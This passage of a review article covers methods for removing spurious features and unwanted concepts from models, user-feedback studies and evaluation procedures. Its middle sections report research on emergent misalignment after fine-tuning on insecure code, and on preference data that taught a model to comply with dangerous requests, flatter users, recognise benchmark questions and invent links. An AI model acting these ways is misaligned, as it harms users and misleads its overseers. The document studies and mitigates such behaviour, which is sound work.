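where each A is accuracy on balanced data: after the ablation, before it, and for a classifier trained directly on the intended property. A score of 1 means that the ablation achieved the whole of the possible improvement. By this formula, SHIFT's result without further training would score (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86, and the 55 neurons would score 0.44.

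The test uses four pairs of professions, where the spurious property is gender, and four pairs of product categories, where it is the reviewer's sentiment. Karvonen and colleagues applied it to more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs, with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 units. Larger autoencoders reconstructed the activations more accurately, and their individual units were easier to interpret. But for most designs, the larger autoencoders scored worse at removing spurious properties, however many units the researchers switched off, from 5 to 500.

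This is probably because a larger autoencoder splits a concept into narrower ones. It might have separate units for women in medicine, women in sport and so on, rather than one unit for women, and a user would have to find and reject all of them. A related problem is absorption. If a unit for "actress" already implies a woman, the penalty on active units makes the general unit less likely to respond to that word as well. Someone who switched off the general unit would then miss "actress", and couldn't tell this from the unit's name.

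The Matryoshka autoencoder learns broad and narrow concepts together and generally improved with size. It had the best removal scores on Gemma-2-2B, a model with about two billion parameters, although its reconstruction was slightly worse. The advantage did not appear on the much smaller Pythia-160M, perhaps because that model represents the concepts less clearly. Researchers still use the score to compare new designs. *Aligned Training* (2026), for example, reports consistent gains over a standard autoencoder on Pythia-160M.

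Evidence from images also suggests that a user has to reject groups of units rather than single units. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested eight units of an autoencoder for an aircraft classifier. Suppressing one unit across the whole image lowered the score of the correct class by only 0.098 on average, and suppressing it only where it was most active lowered the score by 0.007. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (Chen, Li and Peng, 2026) instead traces how concepts influence one another across layers. It reports an 11.0% improvement over earlier methods at removing spurious cues from photographs of land birds and water birds.

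### Removing a concept while the model learns

SHIFT corrects a classifier after it has learned the wrong rule. Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, tries to stop a model from learning the rule in the first place. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller data set. The method takes candidate directions in the model's activations, either from a sparse autoencoder or from principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the activations vary most. Someone labels the directions, and the developers remove the unwanted ones throughout fine-tuning. For a direction *v* of length 1, removal replaces the activations *h* with

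h′ = h − (h · v) v.

The model can't reduce its training loss by using that direction, so it has to find another way to fit the data.

The main test in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) used a model with 32 billion parameters that was trained to write insecure code. Such training can also make a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions (emergent misalignment). The aim was to teach the model the coding task while preventing the harmful answers. Without correction, 4.0% of the model's coherent answers to general questions were misaligned, and it wrote insecure code in 93.9% of the coding tests. Removing directions from principal component analysis reduced these figures to 0.5% and 84.8%, and removing directions from an autoencoder reduced them to 2.4% and 87.3%. The method therefore prevented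 much of the unwanted behaviour but also some of the intended learning.

### Leaving the concept in place

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues argue that removing the concept goes too far, because the model may have had good uses for it before fine-tuning and the problem is the new connection between the concept and the task. In the two-neuron example, the server's direction overlaps with the directions for both sports, so removing everything along it also removes some of the evidence for hockey. Post B's score falls to 1.56, compared with 3.0 when only the server's unit is turned off.

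The connection often comes from how the data was put together. A language model wrote the insecure code after being told to hide vulnerabilities as a malicious programmer would, so the examples all shared a malicious character as well as a task. Fine-tuning on similar code presented as teaching material did not produce emergent misalignment.

Their alternative, called GRASP, blocks new reliance on the concept in three stages:

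1. Fine-tune the model in the ordinary way, and record the change ΔW in each weight matrix it updates.
2. Find the strongest single pattern in each ΔW. This consists of an input direction *v* and an output direction *u*, which a standard calculation called singular value decomposition provides.
3. Discard the fine-tuned model and start again from the original. At every training step, subtract from each gradient *g* the part that follows the pattern:

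g ← g − ⟨g, u vᵀ⟩ u vᵀ.

The term in brackets measures how much of the gradient lies along the pattern u vᵀ. If *u* and *v* each pick out a single neuron, the subtraction sets one entry of the gradient to zero, so the corresponding weight keeps its original value. Suppose an earlier version of the toy classifier had a weight of 0.3 on "host", and fine-tuning would raise it to 2.0. Deleting the word removes the weight, while gradient projection leaves it at 0.3.

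Nobody has to name the spurious concept beforehand. The method relies on the malicious character being the same in every example, so that its effects on the weights add up along one direction, while a varied task spreads its effects over many. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that the match between the pattern found and the true one is at least

1 − 2M / (α√r),

minus a term that shrinks as the data set grows. Here α is the average strength of the spurious concept's effect on the gradients, M is the strength of the task's average effect, and *r* is the number of directions over which the task spreads. If α is five times M and *r* is 16, the match is at least 0.9, where 1 is perfect. If *r* is 1, the guarantee falls to 0.6.

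The proof assumes that the spurious concept has a much stronger effect than the task. If it doesn't, the strongest pattern may be part of the task, and the procedure would block something the developers wanted the model to learn. The researchers suggest inspecting the pattern before deciding whether to remove it, so a person would have a role similar to the judge's in SHIFT.

On insecure code, the results were as follows. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

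| Method | Misaligned answers (%) | Insecure code (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 4.0 | 93.9 |
| Concept ablation, principal components | 0.5 | 84.8 |
| Concept ablation, autoencoder | 2.4 | 87.3 |
| Gradient projection, labelled direction, 1 epoch | 0.6 | 78.8 |
| Gradient projection, labelled direction, 2 epochs | 3.3 | 93.6 |
| GRASP, 2 epochs | 0.0 | 86.2 |
| GRASP, 3 epochs | 0.0 | 92.3 |

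The labelled direction came from the difference in activations between answers a judge had marked as aligned and those it had marked as misaligned. Blocking it worked for one epoch, but by the second the same behaviour had returned through other directions. This resembles "relay" taking over from "host". With GRASP, the behaviour did not return this way within three epochs.

Two further tests used a model with 1.5 billion parameters. One fine-tuned it on subtly bad medical advice, and the aim was again to confine the behaviour to the training topic. The other used financial advice from Reddit, where 70% of the posts leaned politically to the right. Here the ablation methods used the pattern that GRASP had found, so the methods differed only in how they acted on it. Adherence measures how closely medical answers followed the style of the training data, and content measures the substance of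 financial answers, both on a scale from 0 to 5.

| Method | Medical: misaligned (%) | Medical: adherence | Political: right-leaning (probability) | Political: content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | – | – | 0.336 | 1.69 |
| No correction | 2.7 | 2.28 | 0.473 | 0.77 |
| Ablation during training | 1.3 | 2.85 | 0.459 | 0.87 |
| Ablation when answering | 0.3 | 1.18 | 0.416 | 0.82 |
| GRASP | 0.5 | 2.28 | 0.397 | 0.99 |

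GRASP more than halved the political drift. On the medical data, ablation during answering prevented slightly more misalignment, but it damaged the medical answers and made the model refuse 65 of 800 general questions. Ablation during training preserved the medical style better than GRASP did, so the objection to removing concepts doesn't hold on every measure. The financial test is weak evidence that useful learning was preserved, because every fine-tuned model gave less substantial advice than the original.

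### Showing a user what preference data would teach

Language models usually learn how to answer from preference data. A model may pick up any concept that distinguishes the chosen answers from the rejected ones, including those that nobody meant to reward. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) show these concepts to a user before training, so that the user can decide which ones the model may learn.

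They worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B and Dolci, an open collection of about 260,000 preference pairs. An autoencoder with some 65,000 units processed both answers in every pair. Because single units were often too narrow, the researchers grouped units that tended to be active together, which gave 814 clusters. For one pair of answers and one cluster of *n* units, the preference signal is

u = (units active only in the chosen answer − units active only in the rejected answer) / n,

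where a unit counts as active if it responds to more than 1% of the answer's tokens. Suppose that a cluster of ten units relates to refusing a request. If one of them is active only in the chosen answer and six only in the rejected one, *u* is −0.5.

The system also groups pairs whose answers have similar content, without looking at which answer people chose. It then compares the average signal in each group with the average in all other pairs. If the refusal cluster averages −0.30 in pairs about dangerous requests and −0.05 in the other pairs, the difference is −0.25, and training on the data would make the model refuse dangerous requests less often. Subtracting the average of the other pairs matters because chosen answers may activate more units of every kind simply by being longer. The system discards a result if its sign differs between two halves of the data.

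A second view starts from the questions and can separate data that rewards refusing dangerous requests from data that rewards refusing harmless ones. An overall average would mix the two. In both views, a language model writes a short description of each cluster, and the user can read the examples behind it.

To check the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues trained the model on Dolci with direct preference optimisation, which makes chosen answers more likely relative to rejected ones without a separate reward model. The predicted changes in the clusters matched the actual ones closely in the first view (R² = 0.9, where 1 is a perfect fit) and less closely in the second (0.58). Many groups in the second view make up only about 0.1% of the data, so their effects are harder to detect. Goodfire, the company behind the research, presents the method as a replacement for guessing afterwards which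 pairs caused a problem.

The clusters revealed several behaviours that few developers would choose to teach. Some pairs rewarded complying with dangerous requests, and safety tests confirmed that training on Dolci made the model easier to misuse. Others rewarded writing questionable fan fiction, recognising which benchmark a question came from, flattering people who proposed speculative physics, and adding links to answers on sensitive subjects. The trained model invented almost all of the links it produced.

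### Four ways to act on the decision

Bhalla and colleagues derive their methods from a standard result about training on rewards. If training maximises a reward *r* while keeping the model close to its original form, the best model gives an answer *y* to a question *x* with a probability proportional to

π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β),

where π₀ is the original model's probability and β sets how close the new model must stay to it. If the reward is a sum of contributions from separate concepts, each contribution multiplies the probability by its own factor. Suppose that β is 1 and that an answer earns 1 for being helpful and 1 for flattery. The combined factor is e², or 7.4, and without the reward for flattery it would be 2.7. Each method tries to take out the unwanted factor.

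Reward shaping subtracts a concept's contribution directly from the reward. The new reward is r − λs, where *r* is the original reward, *s* is a score for the concept, such as the activity of an autoencoder unit, and λ sets how much to subtract. If flattery earned an answer 1 point of reward and the answer has a flattery score of 2, setting λ to 0.5 cancels that point. A negative λ makes the model learn the concept more strongly.

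Activation steering adds the direction for a concept, such as flattery, to the model's activations during training. The model then already favours flattering answers, so training changes its weights less. In direct preference optimisation, the strength of the update from a pair of answers is proportional to 1 − 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where *z* measures how strongly the model already favours the chosen answer. If steering raises *z* from 0 to 2, this factor falls from 0.5 to 0.12. The developers stop steering after training. Concept ablation fine-tuning instead removes the concept during training.

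Inoculation prompting achieves the same effect by adding an instruction during training to produce the unwanted behaviour, such as flattering the user. The model can then learn to flatter when instructed to, instead of as a general habit. Developers leave the instruction out when people use the model.

Data filtering removes the examples, or the individual tokens, in which a classifier detects the concept.

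### Planted traits and real faults

The researchers first tested the four methods on traits they had planted by rewriting about 5% of the training data. The rewritten answers were overconfident, too cheerful or too formal, avoided taking sides, or kept mentioning goblins. After training on this data, the model mentioned goblins in half of its answers to one set of test questions. All four methods reduced the planted traits, but removing tokens worked less well for traits that affect a whole answer, such as formality.

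They next tried to reduce the heavy formatting that models learn from Dolci, targeting bold type, dashes, emojis, tables or horizontal lines one at a time, all of which a text search could count exactly. Reward shaping and token filtering brought the rates closest to their level before preference training, generally with little loss of general ability. But targeting one kind of formatting usually reduced the others as well. Many of the classifiers had in effect learned to detect elaborate formatting in general. Autoencoder units affected the other kinds less because they represented narrower concepts, but they also removed less of the targeted kind. The splitting that lowers an autoencoder's score in *SAEBench* therefore helps when a user wants to change one narrow behavior.

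The researchers tested corrections for weakened safeguards on four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. A good correction had to increase refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones. Only reward shaping did this fairly consistently. It could also raise the refusal rate for harmful requests above its level before preference training, whereas filtering can only prevent the model from learning something from the data. Inoculation prompts gave no consistent improvement, and the researchers dropped them from this test.

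The researchers first steered towards refusal on the chosen answers, which worked poorly. Many of those answers complied with harmful requests, and training seemed to counteract the steering by weakening the refusal direction itself. Steering towards refusal on the rejected answers worked better, because it accounted for the difference that the model would otherwise have learned from the data.

Faults tied to particular questions were the hardest to correct. Even with the best method for each fault, only the invented links showed a statistically reliable improvement. Filtering out the questionable fan fiction did not fully prevent the model from becoming more willing to write it, probably because an earlier stage of training had included many more such stories. Flattery was already common before preference training, and stronger reward shaping only returned it to that level before general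 ability began to decline. By contrast, the researchers could easily make a model more playful, though this reduced its ability, and stronger shaping reduced it further.

The derivation treats concepts as independent, and these failures occurred mostly where concepts were related. A user may want a model to stop agreeing with false claims but remain polite and agree with true ones. A single direction for flattery is likely to affect all three behaviours. Bhalla and colleagues propose organising concepts into a hierarchy, so that a user could reject one branch and keep the rest, but they have not built this. They also made the choices themselves, so the study doesn't show how well other people could use the system.

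### What the methods need from the model

These methods let people object to a concept as broad as gender or flattery, but most require much more access to the model than LIME or CAIPI do.

| Method | Access needed |
|---|---|
| SHIFT | activations, and an autoencoder for that model |
| Concept ablation fine-tuning | activations during training |
| GRASP | weights and gradients |
| Activation steering | activations during training |
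| Reward shaping | a score for the concept, and control of the training loss |
| Data filtering | a score for the concept, and the ability to retrain |
| Inoculation prompting | the ability to retrain |

Someone who can only send questions to a commercial model cannot use any of these methods. Access to the training data also matters. Ai2 (2026), the institute that publishes Dolci, describes the research as an example of what its open data and models make possible.

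Data filtering and inoculation prompting come closest to being model-agnostic. Bhalla and colleagues took their concept scores from the model they were training, but a developer could in principle compute the scores with an open model and use the filtered data to train a different one. Developers could then apply concept-level feedback to models whose activations they can't see, though only to prevent learning, not to strengthen it.

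Autoencoders also add work. Marks and colleagues trained them for several parts of every layer of Pythia-70M, and name this training as the main obstacle to using larger models. Later designs need less training, and Karvonen and colleagues got good results on the same kind of task with a single autoencoder. But if developers replace the language model, they need a new autoencoder and have to find the units for gender again.

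## How people give feedback, and what it does to their trust

Simulated feedback is usually complete and correct, but a real user may misread an explanation, object to a useful feature or get bored. Giving feedback can also change how much people trust a model, which affects whether they keep using it.

### Whether people want to give feedback and do it well

For *Interacting Meaningfully with Machine Learning Systems*, Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues (2009) gave 13 students with no background in computer science printed emails that a classifier had sorted into four folders. Each printout explained the choice of folder by a rule, by words that counted for and against it, or by a similar email from the training data. The students could write anything on the printouts, and they thought aloud as they worked.

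Participants gave 331 criticisms and suggestions. Of these, 53% were about which words the classifier should use, and 12% were about how much a word should count. Another 5% were about considering features in combination, which someone can't express by deleting or labelling a word. Two thirds of the feedback drew on common sense or knowledge of English, so most of it didn't require an expert.

The students disagreed with the classifier about 28% of the emails and were wrong in about one in five of these cases, judging by how the emails' owner had filed them. After their corrections, 71% to 72% of the emails were in the right folder, whichever explanation the students had seen. The two algorithms behind the explanations had classified 60% and 75% of the whole collection correctly, so the students improved on the weaker one but apparently not on the stronger one.

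Nine of the 13 students found the rules easiest to understand. The words that counted against a folder confused people, and only three students could give a roughly correct explanation of a choice based on similar emails.

Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *No Explainability without Accountability*, tested what happens when people get explanations but can't respond to them. Participants reviewed 20 emails that a naive Bayes classifier had labelled as hockey or baseball. Half saw the three most influential words highlighted in each email. A third gave no feedback, a third confirmed or corrected the labels, and a third named three words per email and the class they indicated. One experiment used a weak classifier and another a strong one, with 180 people in each. The researchers applied the feedback only afterwards, so improvements to the classifier couldn't affect participants' opinions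 of it.

| Average accuracy (%) | Weak classifier | Strong classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Before feedback | 76.5 | 94.4 |
| After feedback on labels | 83.6 | 95.1 |
| After feedback on words | 86.2 | 95.8 |

The strong classifier had less to gain from 20 emails because it had already been trained on 200, while the weak one had been trained on 16. People's feedback helped about as much whether or not they saw the highlighted words.

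With the weak classifier, explanations made people more frustrated and less trusting, because they showed that it relied on poor words. Being able to give feedback reduced frustration and increased trust, so explanations with no way to give feedback were the worst combination. Few people were frustrated with the strong classifier, but those who had to supply words without seeing an explanation trusted it less than those who neither saw an explanation nor gave feedback. In both experiments, people rated the ability to give feedback as very important (averaging 6.4 and 6.3 out of 7), but these ratings don't show how often they would give it in everyday use.

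### Corrections that make sense one at a time

A user can make a series of sensible corrections without improving the model. Wu, Weld and Heer (2019), in *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, asked 25 people with some knowledge of machine learning to improve a random forest that classified film reviews as positive or negative. The screen showed one word at a time, with ten short extracts containing it and the model's scores with and without the word. Participants chose to keep or delete each word, and the system updated the model before showing the next one. Each person judged 56 words.

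The scores shown to participants came from 100 reviews set aside from the rest. On those reviews, the average F1 score rose from 0.767 to 0.807. On 2,500 other reviews, it fell from 0.774 to 0.763. The fall was small enough to be due to chance, but the improvement that participants saw did not carry over to new reviews.

Selection alone can produce such a gap. Suppose that deleting a word changes the model's answer on two of the 100 reviews, and that each change is as likely to correct an answer as to spoil one. A user who keeps whichever version scores higher gets two more reviews right a quarter of the time and loses nothing otherwise, an average gain of half a percentage point per word. Ten such decisions add five points on average to the accuracy on these reviews without improving accuracy on new ones.

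Wu and colleagues estimated that the emotional strength of a word influenced the participants' decisions about three times as much as the score did, and found a similar ratio among 100 crowd workers who judged words with invented scores. But a word's usual meaning can also mislead people. Qu, Arguello and Wang point out that the word "problems" is a sign of a positive product review, perhaps because satisfied customers write that they had no problems. A user who saw the word on its own might delete it or label it as negative.

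Wu and colleagues found no reliable overall benefit from editing features this way in 97,200 simulated runs with three data sets and three kinds of classifier. On average, the edits helped slightly with 500 labelled examples and hurt slightly with 5,000. Feature labels also help most when labelled data is scarce.

These results seem to contradict the experiment in which crowd workers improved a newsgroup classifier by deleting words, but the two experiments used different kinds of test data. The newsgroup classifier relied on accidental patterns in its training data, and Ribeiro and his co-authors tested it on web pages from elsewhere. Wu and colleagues took their test reviews from the same source as the training reviews, so their test could not show the main benefit of deleting a spurious feature, which is better accuracy on data from other sources. Testing on data from the same source can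 even discourage people from making the right correction, as the newsgroup test scores would have done.

Wu and colleagues suggest giving people an overview of the whole model before asking for changes, and focusing them on the quality of the training data and patterns in the errors. They did not test whether an overview helps. An overview could show a user that a word responsible for one mistake is useful in fifty other reviews. But it wouldn't prevent the selection effect if the user still checked the same score after every change.

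### The order in which people see errors

Nourani and colleagues reported in 2021 that people who see many of a model's errors early may distrust it from then on, while people who see many early successes may stop checking its answers. If this also happened when people correct explanations, the quality of their feedback would depend on which examples they saw first.

Pesenti and colleagues ran two experiments with 713 participants in total. People saw blurred photographs, each with a box that supposedly showed where an image classifier had found a face, and had six seconds to confirm or move the box. The classifier did not exist, and the researchers had chosen the boxes themselves, which let them control when the errors occurred.

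In the first experiment, 359 people judged 40 images each, and 60% of the classifier's boxes were correct. One group saw most of the errors in the first half, another saw most of them in the second half, and a third saw them evenly spread. In the table, accuracy is the share of the correct box that the participant's box covered, and agreement is the share of the classifier's box that the participant's box covered.

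| When most errors occurred | Accuracy | Agreement with wrong boxes on hard images | Rating of the model (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.76 | 0.19 | 3.06 |
| Evenly spread | 0.75 | 0.24 | 3.11 |
| Late | 0.76 | 0.24 | 3.13 |

The order in which people saw the model's errors made almost no difference to overall accuracy or to how they rated the model. On hard images with misplaced boxes, people who had seen more errors early followed the classifier's box less closely, which is, if anything, an advantage. Image difficulty affected accuracy far more, with averages of 0.88 on easy images and 0.62 on hard ones.

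The second experiment had 354 participants and two sessions of 40 images, separated by a pretend update. In the first session, the boxes were correct 40%, 60% or 80% of the time, depending on the group. The second session was the same for everyone. Accuracy in that session averaged 0.78 in all three groups, and average agreement with the classifier ranged only from 0.61 to 0.63. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people reset their expectations when they hear that a model has changed.

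They argue that the earlier studies differed too much from a normal correction session to settle the question. Nourani's participants chose which items to inspect and couldn't correct the model, whereas Pesenti's participants had to respond to every box. In 2020, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan found no effect of order on trust, but they looked only at differences between sessions and relied on questionnaires.

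The new experiments are larger and measure what people did, so they are better evidence for tasks of this kind. But most people can recognize a face even in a blurred photograph, whereas someone judging whether a heat map covers the right part of a medical scan might depend more on a first impression of the model.

### Correcting errors and judging the model

Giving feedback can change people's opinion of a model even if the model stays the same. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) describes three experiments with systems whose accuracy stayed at 80%. Participants worked through three rounds and estimated the system's accuracy after each.

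| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 107 crowd workers | 144 crowd workers | 94 students |
| System's task | finding faces in photographs | telling history texts from computer science texts | same as experiment 2, with the order of the rounds varied |
| Most detailed feedback | deleting and drawing boxes | editing a list of the five most relevant words | same as experiment 2 |
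| Effect of giving it | people thought the system had changed for the worse | none found | none found |
| Perceived accuracy over the rounds, all groups | fell | rose | rose |

In the first experiment, all participants judged whether each result was right, and some also corrected the boxes. Those who did had a more negative view of how the system had changed. Honeycutt and colleagues also conclude that correcting boxes lowered trust and perceived accuracy, as it had in their 2020 study. The expanded experiment, which reuses part of the earlier data, supports that conclusion less clearly. Trust did not differ significantly between the groups, and the difference in perceived accuracy was borderline (p = 0.050). Telling people that the system was learning from their answers made no significant difference.

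In the text experiments, one group gave no feedback, another corrected the predicted subject and rated the words, and a third also edited the list of words. The three groups did not differ significantly in trust, perceived accuracy or how relevant they found the words.

Honeycutt and colleagues attribute the contrast to the kind of judgment involved. A box either contains a face or doesn't, so people who correct one spend time on an obvious mistake and then remember it. Choosing the five words that best show a passage is about history is partly a matter of opinion, so editing the list may feel more like teaching the system one's own view. The researchers cite earlier work on a citation recommender, where users who could adjust the system's weights found the same recommendations more relevant. People in the text experiments may also have come to accept the system's choice of words, which would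 explain why they thought it was improving.

The evidence for this explanation is indirect, because the experiments also differed in other ways. One used images and the others used text. The word lists in the text experiments explained a prediction, while the box around a face in the image experiment was part of the answer. The results of Smith-Renner and colleagues also don't fit the explanation well. Choosing three important words in an email is a matter of opinion too, yet people who did this rated the weak classifier as less accurate than people who gave no feedback did, even though they trusted it more.

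### Naming what a robot has not learned

People may give better feedback if the system asks about a specific feature. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, studied a robot arm that learns to carry a mug from people who guide it by hand. A good path keeps the mug upright, stays close to the table, and avoids both the laptop and people. The robot learns a weight θ_i for each of these four features. It assumes that a person chooses a path τ with a probability proportional to

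exp( Σ β_i · θ_i · φ_i(τ) ),

where φ_i(τ) measures feature *i* along the path and β_i is the attention the person pays to that feature. If β_i is zero, θ_i has no effect on the probability. The robot then can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or just wasn't thinking about it.

The method identifies relevant features that vary unusually widely between demonstrations. Suppose the mug stays upright every time, but its distance from the laptop ranges from 10 to 60 centimetres. The person was probably not attending to the laptop, so the robot tells the person it is uncertain about this feature and asks for more demonstrations. When the system learns from both sets, it uses a high β for the laptop feature in the new demonstrations and a low β in the old ones. It does the opposite for the other features. This links the person's attention to a particular weight, which Nayak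 and colleagues did not do when they trained a reward model to predict people's reasons.

Twelve people tried three ways of being asked for a demonstration by a real robot arm. The robot either gave no further guidance, first performed the path it currently rated best, or named the feature. In this study, the researchers chose the feature in advance, so the robot always named the right one. The reward column shows how much the quality of the system's preferred paths changed after learning, on a scale where the best and worst available paths are 1 apart.

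| Before the demonstration | Change in reward | Workload score | Preferred by |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 people |
| Robot performs its current path | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 people |
| Robot names the feature | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 people |

Only naming the feature improved the learned reward, and the differences in workload and preference were not significant. The improvement depended on the adjusted β values, which the researchers used only in the third condition because it was the only one in which they told people what to attend to. Without the adjustment, the third condition also lowered the reward, by 0.017. With the adjustment in all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant. So naming the feature may help mainly because it establishes how the system should interpret the demonstrations.

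After watching the robot's path, people often misidentified the feature it had failed to learn, but after hearing the feature named, most of them focused on it. The wording was ambiguous, however. When the robot said it was uncertain about the distance to the laptop, some people demonstrated a safe working distance and others moved as far away as possible. Some who preferred watching the robot's path said it gave them something concrete to correct. Merker and colleagues suggest combining the feature's name with a visual demonstration of the intended behaviour.

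### Planning a feedback session

While a model is still weak, developers should offer explanations with a way to respond to them. Each questionable word should come with several examples of its use, so that users can see why "problems" might indicate a positive review. Simple rules or short lists of words suit most people better than similar examples, though four of Stumpf's 13 students found another kind of explanation easier than rules. *LIMEADE* (2020) describes a system that lets users respond in the explanation's terms even if the model uses different features. The system turns their advice into artificial examples and retrains the model on them.

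Showing users a score after every change encourages them to keep changes that help only on the examples being scored. Developers could instead show a score after each batch of changes, which gives users fewer opportunities to keep a change that raised the score by chance.

Pesenti and colleagues found only small effects from the order of examples, so shuffling them within a session should be enough, and the same people can return after an update. Users should have more time for hard examples and be able to answer "not sure", which Smith-Renner's participants chose for 7% to 8% of the emails when asked for the correct label.

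Asking several people about the same example can reduce errors, although none of these studies tested how many people are needed. If each person is wrong one time in five and their errors are independent, a majority of three is wrong about 10% of the time and a majority of five about 6%. But a majority can't correct a mistake that most people share, like the one that made the abuse classifier in the FIND study more biased. For subjects that require expertise, one expert may therefore be more useful than many non-experts.

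Developers should also tell users when their feedback will take effect. In the experiment with the weak classifier, 53% of the people who had given no feedback still expected the classifier to correct an earlier mistake, and only 13% explained that it had nothing to learn from. Honeycutt and colleagues cite research in which people were more frustrated when their feedback seemed to have no effect than when they were never asked for any.

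Users can't reliably judge the effect of their feedback from memory, since people thought that unchanged systems had become better or worse. It is clearer to show them predictions and explanations for the same examples before and after the update, much as EluciDebug marks changes with arrows. The comparison should include examples where the predictions got worse, so that users can undo harmful corrections and don't trust the model too much.

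## Checking that a correction worked

A successful correction can lower accuracy on the ordinary test set, because the spurious feature usually predicts the right answer there too. This happened with the newsgroup classifier.

For example, suppose the mail server points to the right sport in 90% of the posts in a collection. The original classifier correctly labels 98% of those posts, but only 40% of the posts where the server points to the wrong sport. After the correction, it correctly labels 85% of both kinds.

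| Test data | Server points to the right sport (%) | Original accuracy (%) | Corrected accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90 | 92.2 | 85.0 |
| Balanced | 50 | 69.0 | 85.0 |
| Reversed | 10 | 45.8 | 85.0 |

If *s* is the share of posts where the server is right, and *a* and *b* are the accuracies on posts where it is right and wrong, the overall accuracy is

s · a + (1 − s) · b.

The correction lowers *a* by 13 points and raises *b* by 45, so overall accuracy falls whenever *s* is above 45/58, or about 78%. A correction that only damaged the model would also lower overall accuracy, so developers need to check the accuracy of each group separately.

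To check whether a correction worked, developers divide the test examples into groups by class and by whether the spurious feature is present, then compute two measures. Worst-group accuracy is the model's accuracy on the group where it does worst. Average group accuracy is the mean of the group accuracies, so small groups count as much as large ones.

### A test procedure

1. Divide the test examples into these groups, and do the same for a separate validation set.
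2. Train four models: the original, one with extra labels that took people as long to provide as the feedback did, one with the same amount of feedback placed at random, and the corrected one. Try equally many settings for each, and train each from several random starts.
3. Choose the settings by accuracy in the validation groups.
4. Measure every model on ordinary data, on data without the spurious feature, and on data where the feature points to the wrong class. Report the accuracy of each group.
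5. Add or remove the feature in single test examples, change as little else as possible, and record how the predictions change.
6. Explain the models with a method that played no part in the correction.
7. Compare the models example by example, counting the examples that only one of them gets right.

Comparing the corrected model with one trained on extra labels shows whether the same effort would have helped as much if spent on labelling. For the reward models corrected with RewardExplainer, ordinary preference data gave part of the same benefit. If the correction method enlarges the training set, as CAIPI does, the model trained on extra labels should also get as many extra examples as the corrected one. Comparing the corrected model with one given random feedback shows whether the content of the feedback matters. The content did not matter when HINT was tested on questions about photographs.

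Testing a model on data without the spurious feature may not reveal the fault. The toy classifier labels a post containing only "puck" as hockey and a post containing only "inning" as baseball, so it gets such posts right despite the large weight on "host". The fault appears only when a baseball post has come through the server. Testing on data in which the spurious correlation is reversed isn't enough either, because a model that had learned to treat "host" as a sign of baseball would do well on it.

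In step 5, developers should record probabilities as well as labels. In the toy classifier, adding "host" to a post with "puck" raises the probability of hockey but doesn't change the label.

How a method's settings are chosen can matter as much as which method is used. *SAGE* (2026) lists results for JTT ("just train twice"), which gives more weight to examples that a first model got wrong. On photographs of celebrities, JTT's worst-group accuracy was 81.1% when the validation set had group labels and 40.6% when it didn't. Average accuracy was 88.0% in both cases, so someone choosing settings by average accuracy would have seen no difference.

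Developers can also try out the procedure on a fault they have planted, because they then know exactly which examples contain it. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni mention that faults can be created in text classifiers by training on a small subset of the data or by adding wrong labels. They also suggest inserting decoy words, as researchers had already inserted patches into images.

### Six methods on the same benchmarks

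In *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022) ran several of these checks on six correction methods. Three were versions of Ross and colleagues' penalty, applied respectively to input gradients, Grad-CAM heat maps and influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affects a prediction. The other three were the contextual decomposition penalty, a version of HINT, and CAIPI's counterexamples.

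The main tests used pictures of handwritten digits and clothing, with the misleading grey squares that Ross and colleagues devised. The uncorrected network classified 78.9% of the digits and 58.3% of the clothing correctly, compared with 98.8% and 89.1% for networks trained on pictures without squares.

The researchers simulated three kinds of feedback. Correct feedback marked the whole square (or, for HINT, the digit or garment), and incomplete feedback marked the top half of that area. Arbitrary feedback marked a small rectangle at the top or bottom edge that contained neither the square nor the digit or garment, so it should have had no effect. The table gives the change in test accuracy, in percentage points.

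| Method | Digits: correct | Digits: incomplete | Digits: arbitrary | Clothing: correct | Clothing: incomplete | Clothing: arbitrary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input-gradient penalty | +19.9 | +19.6 | +3.3 | +31.1 | +24.2 | +1.4 |
| Grad-CAM penalty | +18.5 | +9.5 | −4.2 | +20.3 | +12.4 | +7.9 |
| Influence-function penalty | +20.2 | +17.2 | −22.1 | +29.3 | +16.0 | −37.3 |
| Contextual decomposition | +18.2 | +17.9 | +17.8 | +18.4 | +16.8 | +12.2 |
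| HINT | +17.7 | +17.7 | +4.1 | −0.1 | +21.0 | −3.2 |
| Counterexamples | +20.0 | +6.7 | +0.3 | +29.4 | +3.4 | −1.2 |

On the digits, contextual decomposition gained almost as much from the arbitrary rectangle as from correct feedback, so its gain can't have come from learning which region was irrelevant. Testing it with correct feedback alone would have made it look successful. With the influence-function penalty, by contrast, useless feedback made the network much worse.

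Friedrich and colleagues' conclusion that incomplete feedback is nearly as good as correct feedback holds for the input-gradient penalty on the digits but not for counterexamples, which lost most of their benefit because half of the square remained in every copy. HINT gave odd results on clothing, where marking half of each garment helped a great deal but marking all of it did not help.

The researchers also varied the number of marked pictures. The input-gradient penalty needed only a few dozen to overcome the square, while counterexamples needed considerably more. In a further test, they trained the network for 50 passes through the data before switching the correction on. The network recovered with every method except contextual decomposition and the influence-function penalty, so a developer who discovers a fault late may not have to restart training.

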